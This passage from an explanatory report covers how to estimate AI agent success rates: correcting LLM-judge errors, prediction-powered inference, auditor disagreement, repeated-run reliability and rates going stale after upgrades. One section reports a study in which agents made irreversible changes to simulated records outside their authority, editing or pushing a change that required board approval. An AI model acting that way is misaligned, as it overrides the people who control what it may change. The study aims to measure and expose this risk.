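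The corrected rate is sensitive to mistakes in the judge's estimated error rates. If the specificity were 50% instead of 60%, the corrected rate would be 67%, and if it were 70%, the rate would be 77%. Measuring the specificity requires checking runs by hand. If 100 runs are checked and 73 are correct, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 12 points. Estimating the success rate directly from those 100 runs, without the judge, gives a margin of about nine.

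Choi and colleagues found that this is the usual outcome. They tested 56 combinations of a model and a judge on multiple-choice questions, and the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six. It never did so in a second test that included images. These comparisons favored the judge by assuming that it cost nothing to run and that researchers could choose the ideal mix of correct and wrong examples. One judge gave the right verdict on 84% of the answers it checked but would have required four times as many human labels as a direct audit. High agreement is easy to reach when most answers are correct, as with Nguyen and Tran's experimental checker.

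Lee and colleagues show that a correction using previously measured error rates remains valid when the agent's success rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. Fiedler (2026) gives evidence in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that they often do change. When one judge marked two models' answers to biology questions, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other. In the same case study, a comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the worse one higher with high confidence. A department that upgrades its agent should therefore measure the judge's error rates again.

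### Combining many judged runs with a few checked ones

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that uses the hand-checked runs to measure the judge's average error directly. In the invoice example, it could work like this:

1. The judge rates all 1,000 runs and passes 80%.
2. A person checks 100 random runs without seeing the verdicts, and finds 76 correct. The judge passed 82 of the same 100, so it was six points too generous.
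3. Subtracting six points from 80% gives an estimate of 74%.

The person's checks alone would have given an estimated success rate of 76%. But the judge passed a slightly higher share of runs in the sample than in the whole batch, so the sample was probably a little easier than average, and the method adjusts for this.

A refinement called *PPI++* (2023) gives the judge more weight the more informative it is. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for yes/no results the best version is equivalent, in large samples, to the stratified estimate with runs grouped by the judge's verdict instead of by status. Suppose the judge passed 80% of all runs. If 72 of the 82 audited runs it passed and four of the 18 it failed were correct, the estimate is 0.80 × 72/82 + 0.20 × 4/18, or about 75%.

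Their formulas give these margins for a judge with 95% sensitivity and 60% specificity, a true rate of 73%, 1,000 runs and 100 checks, without the reduction for a finite batch:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Hand checks alone | ±9 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±12 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±8 points |
| PPI++, or grouping by verdict | ±7 points |

Arawjo expresses the gain as an effective number of checks:

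effective checks = *n* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *n* is the number of hand-checked runs, *N* is the total number of runs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the person's. In the example ρ² is 0.375, so 100 hand checks combined with the judge's verdicts are as precise as about 151 hand checks alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using the judge below 0.2. *PPI++* notes that with a poor judge, the original method can be less precise than the hand checks alone.

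The method also fails if the checked runs are not a random sample. If the person checks only runs that users complained about, the six-point correction applies only to those runs. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* that no version of the method fixes this when the choice of runs depends on the runs' results, and that an estimate from the hand checks alone is biased too.

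If a team tunes the judge by rewriting its instructions until it agrees with those 100 checked runs, the judge's measured error will be too small. Arawjo counts even informal adjustments made after a glance at the disagreements as tuning, and recommends using separate runs for it. He also suggests at least 30 hand checks for each group of results, with 15 as an absolute minimum.

Old checks can be misleading even if they were random. Suppose the agent got 90% of invoices right in January, when the person did the checks, but only 70% in March. The same judge would pass 89.5% in January, half a point too few, and 78.5% in March. Adding January's half point to March's pass rate gives 79%, nine points too high. Correcting for the judge's sensitivity and specificity would give the correct 70% if those two rates had not changed. This method is less precise than adding the difference when the random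 checks are fresh, but safer when only the agent's success rate has shifted. Fresh random checks each month avoid having to choose between the two methods.

### When auditors disagree

Every estimate so far treats the auditor's verdict as the truth. Suppose a second auditor independently checks the same 100 reported successes. The first finds 12 wrong and the second finds 16, but only ten runs are on both lists. The auditors agree on 92 of the 100 runs, but two people who marked runs at random in those proportions would still agree on about 76.

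Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score, corrected for chance, is (0.92 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or about 0.67, where 0.92 is the observed agreement and 0.76 is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

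In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Only 11 used a measure that fitted their design and explained the choice. Caban classifies the other 44 (80%) as having a missing, unsuitable or incompletely reported measure. The 80% is less certain than the count of 26, because Caban and three language models each classified all the papers, and the share they placed in this group ranged from 61% to 84%.

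Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate different failures, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. Five of the 55 papers involved no rating. Others graded runs with a fixed program, which gives the same verdict on a run every time, so only a comparison with human verdicts can show how often it is wrong. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes such a comparison on OSWorld tasks. Two annotators looked for correct runs that the test program had marked as failures. One found 37 and the other 35, with 34 in common. In one of these runs, the task didn't specify where to add a column, and the program accepted only one position.

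An accounts department can show how much disagreement between auditors affects its estimate by calculating the success rate twice. If a run counts as wrong when either auditor rejects it, 18 of the 100 reported successes are wrong and the estimated success rate is 79.8%. If it counts as wrong only when both reject it, 10 are wrong and the estimate is 87.6%. This gap of almost eight points is separate from the sampling error, and checking more invoices won't close it.

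The auditors should then look at the eight disputed runs. If one auditor missed a wrong amount, they can correct the verdict. If they disagree about whether a vague description in the ledger counts as an error, the department has to write a rule and recheck the whole sample against it.

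## Whether a rate from one deployment holds in another

A careful audit can establish that an agent got about 86% of one office's invoices right. A second office considering the same agent has different invoices and staff, and it may get a newer version of the model. The agent's rate there could be much higher or lower, even though the 86% is correct for the first office.

### What people choose to hand over

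People tend to give an agent the tasks they expect it to manage. Kodandaram and colleagues caution that their 52.5% success rate for blind computer users applies only to tasks the participants chose to attempt. Some participants did not give the agent tasks involving banking, passwords or personal documents. After the agent failed at advanced formatting in Word, some also stopped asking for similar edits in OneNote, a note-taking program. The tasks people avoided were not logged, so nobody knows how the agent would have done on them.

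An agent's success rate can rise without any improvement in the agent, because staff learn which tasks to give it. Suppose an agent gets 95% of simple invoices right and 50% of complicated ones. In January, staff give it 100 of each, and it gets 145 of 200 right, or 72.5%. By March, they have learned to do most of the complicated ones themselves, so they give it 100 simple invoices and 20 complicated ones. It gets 105 of 120 right, or 87.5%. The March rate would be much too high an estimate for an office that planned to give the agent all its invoices.

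The way people choose tasks for an agent can also lower a rate, because they sometimes delegate what they find hardest. Participants in the study saw value in using an agent for tedious or technical jobs, and some jobs that are slow with a screen reader take a sighted colleague seconds. The 52.5% could therefore be too high or too low for another group of users.

Tasks that sound alike can also differ in difficulty. The agents could set a Word document's margins to "narrow", a menu option, but failed on custom margins, which required opening a dialog box and filling in several fields. An office with a house style for margins would get worse results than one that uses the standard settings.

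Kodandaram and colleagues later ran the same commands with four other models, which succeeded on 37.9% to 48.5% of them. This comparison may have favoured GPT-5, the model in the original deployment, because participants had already learned to avoid some of the things it did badly. All the commands were in English and for Windows desktop programs, so the results may not hold for web applications or other operating systems.

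### Help that users cannot see

An agent's success rate may include work done by people. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can phone businesses to book a haircut or ask whether an item is in stock. The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report based on internal company posts, describes a September 2026 test in which contractors placed some of these calls. Meta had turned the feature on for half of its employees. A vice-president wrote that in some tests human callers could raise the success rate to 95–98%, compared with a "lower percentage" for AI calls. After employees complained about privacy and the lack of disclosure, she said Meta had withdrawn the feature for now.

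*Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes posts that do not define a successful call or give the AI's own success rate. Koebler writes that it is unclear how often people took over. One tester learned only after the call that the caller had been human. If Meta had asked that tester to rate Muse, the rating would have partly reflected the human contractor's performance.

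Whether a call completed by a contractor after the agent hands it off should count as a success depends on what the rate is for. Suppose a service receives 100 requests for calls. The agent keeps 60 and completes 45 of them. It hands the other 40 to contractors, who complete 38.

| What the reader wants to know | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| How often the service gets the call done | 83 of 100 | 83% |
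| How often the agent gets it done without help | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| How often the agent succeeds on calls it keeps | 45 of 60 | 75% |

The 83% applies to a customer who buys the whole service, contractors included, but not to an office that wants to run the agent without a call centre. That office's rate on the same requests would be at least 45%, and could reach 85% if the agent would have completed all 40 of the calls it handed over. The 75% is probably too optimistic, since an agent is likely to hand over the harder calls. The supplier could measure the agent's unaided rate by withholding human help from a random share of requests and counting how many the agent completes.

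Some failures depend on who answers the agent's call. One Meta employee reported that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI. A success rate from calls to hairdressers might therefore not apply to calls to insurers, even if the agent speaks equally well to both.

AI assistants have long relied on hidden human help, which companies have disclosed unevenly. According to Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, Google said in 2019 that about a quarter of the calls placed by its phone assistant Duplex began with a human caller. Of the calls that began with the AI, 15% needed a person to step in. These figures imply that about 64% of calls involved no human operator, but they don't show how many of those calls succeeded. Perplexity, an AI search company, acknowledged that people occasionally helped its shopping agent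 but did not disclose how often. Media reports put the human share of tasks at around 70% for M, an assistant that Facebook tried out a decade ago.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that completes a task today may fail at the same task tomorrow. If it has a probability *p* of succeeding on each independent attempt at a task, then over *k* attempts:

- the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
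- the chance of success on every attempt is *p*^*k*

If an agent's chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is 80%, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but the chance that it succeeds all ten times is only 11%. Researchers average these two probabilities over many tasks and call the averages pass@*k* and pass^*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can run an agent ten times and keep the version that works, while pass^*k* suits an office that needs the same report every week and has to send out whatever the agent produces.

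In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which an agent using GPT-5 attempted each of OSWorld's desktop tasks ten times. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and every time on about 36%, so its results varied between attempts on about 42% of the tasks.

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average as one with an 80% chance of success on every task. The first agent is much easier to work with, because staff can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

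Newer models have the same problem to a lesser degree. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's results in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its success rate on a single attempt must be between 62.5% and about 91%, and it would reach 91% only if every question were equally difficult. A buyer who saw only the single-attempt rate could therefore greatly overestimate the model's consistency.

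### How often a clean test misses damage

Repeated runs matter most when a failure does harm. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models on 20 tasks involving simulated customer-service and IT records, in a total of 2,128 runs. Every run started from a fresh copy of the database. Software compared the records before and after each run, and counted an irreversible change outside the agent's authority as damage. In one task, a change to a computer system needed a board's approval, so the agent was supposed to stop and wait. DeepSeek-v3.2 did damage in 4 of 32 runs of this task, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 5 of 32.

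If a problem occurs in 4 of 32 runs, or 12.5%, a single run has an 87.5% chance of not showing it. A company that tested the agent eight times before giving it access to company records would have about a 34% chance (0.875^8) of missing the problem. It would need 23 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

Even the 34% is uncertain, because it is based on only 32 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the damage rate is about 3.5% to 29%, so the chance of eight clean runs could be from 6% to 75%.

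"Damage" also covers changes that vary widely in seriousness. Of the 20 damaging runs at this task by the three models in Khurdi's main confirmatory test, 18 left the status of the planned change alone. In those runs, the agents edited descriptions, notes or plans without authority, which is wrong but less serious than pushing the change through.

No model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 out of 16 runs. More capable models did damage on fewer tasks. The smallest model did damage on seven of the 20, while each of the four most capable did damage on one, and still only on some runs. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke damage some of the time, so these rates don't indicate how often office agents cause harm.

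An audit with one run per task can estimate how often an agent does such damage overall, so Khurdi's conclusion that these audits are "structurally blind" to it is too strong. If an agent does damage in 12.5% of an office's runs, a random sample of 100 runs will contain about 12 damaging ones, even if each run is a different task. But one run per task is a poor way to decide whether an agent can be trusted with a particular task, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

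### Why the same task gives different results

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested several explanations for inconsistent results. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the researchers first removed this randomness from three smaller models. Two became more consistent and one less so, but the share of tasks each model completed on every attempt was still much lower than its average success rate.

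With larger models, the researchers changed the look of the screen without affecting the task, clarified the instructions, and supplied plans based on earlier attempts. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved on all three attempts.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the screen | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
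| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Clearer instructions and a plan refined twice | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Clearer instructions helped all three models, although Kimi's gain on this measure was small enough to be due to chance. Some of the original requests had several reasonable readings, and the checking software accepted only one. The researchers used that software to write the clearer versions, so they knew what it would accept. An office has no such software, but it can tell the agent what a correct ledger entry must contain. If staff in one office write precise requests and staff in another write "please deal with the attached", the second office should expect less consistent results from the same agent.

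The plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The cosmetic changes clearly hurt only Claude, which had been the most consistent model. An office can't assume that what helped one model will help another, or that a cosmetic redesign of its ledger program will leave the agent's results unchanged.

### How fast a rate goes out of date

A supplier can change an agent without changing its name. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compared Anthropic's model Fable 5 before its withdrawal and after its re-release. The re-released version had a new safety filter, which sent blocked requests to an older model. The success rate on software-engineering tasks fell by about 10 percentage points to 54.8%. Almost all the loss came from diagnosing faults in running systems, where the rate fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The rate on professional-services tasks barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%. A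 consultancy might therefore have noticed no change in its client work, while its IT department found the agent much worse at diagnosing faults.

Offices also change their agents, for example by rewriting the standing instructions. Such changes greatly affected how often Voroshilov's simulated agent emailed ineligible people. The systems an agent connects to change too. If the company buys a competitor and merges the two supplier lists, the agent may face dozens of pairs like the two Harrows.

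Models themselves have improved very quickly. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, most of them real past jobs in fields such as architecture, video, design and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with a paid professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The best agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Less than eight months later, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026. Anyone who still relied on the 2.5% figure after those 13 months would have underestimated the best agent's pass rate by a factor of more than 16.

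The models account for only part of this rise. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety also used stronger harnesses, allowed up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. An office that changes only the model may gain less, and the center did not measure how much each change contributed.

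### Why a better model still needs a new check

An upgrade can bring much larger gains on some work than on other work. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, and the score on a test of business workflows rose from 31.4% to 51.4%. On a version of OSWorld, the score rose only from 83.5% to 89.3%. An accounts department therefore cannot use a general multiplier to update a rate it measured before an upgrade. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require interaction with people, so its scores are weak evidence about work in which the agent has to ask a colleague what a request means.

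A new version of an agent can have a higher success rate and still make mistakes the old one didn't. Suppose the old version gets 90 of 100 invoices right and the new one gets 94. The new version may have fixed seven errors and introduced three. Clerks who knew where the old version went wrong would then be checking in the wrong places. Staff may also give a better agent harder work, so the office's success rate could stay the same or even fall although the agent has improved.

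The check itself can stop working. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its average pass rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Passed by human evaluators | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

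The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it greatly exaggerated how good the new ones were. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. These defects were visible only in the 3D file. As agents get better at producing work that looks finished, a judge that goes by appearances will overstate their success even more.

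The research organisation Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects, by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on their successors and four other models. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. These results are specific to Epoch's work, but another organisation could run the same kind of test on its own work.

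### What a field report should describe

A reader can judge whether a published rate is likely to apply elsewhere only if the report describes the deployment. For an invented invoice agent, the description could be quite short:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task mix | 820 invoices from known suppliers and 180 from new ones; staff kept foreign-currency invoices for themselves |
| Permissions | The agent could create ledger entries and email suppliers, but could not change bank details or approve payments |
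| Human involvement | Clerks restarted 31 runs and corrected 22 entries; nobody reviewed the others before payment |
| Version | Exact model release and settings, any fallback model, the harness, the standing instructions and the ledger program |
| Dates | 1 to 30 September 2026; the instructions changed on 14 September |

The list should include permissions because they can affect results as much as the software does, as they did at one of the GraphFlow clinics. The date of a change matters because a single rate for September would combine results from two different agents, so the report should give the results before and after 14 September separately.

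The report should also give a separate success rate for each kind of task. Suppose the agent got 95% of invoices from known suppliers right and 70% of those from new ones, for an overall rate of 90.5%. A second office that receives equal numbers of each could expect about 82.5%, provided both rates hold there. If the report has no rate for foreign-currency invoices and the second office wants the agent to handle them, it will have to check a sample of its own.
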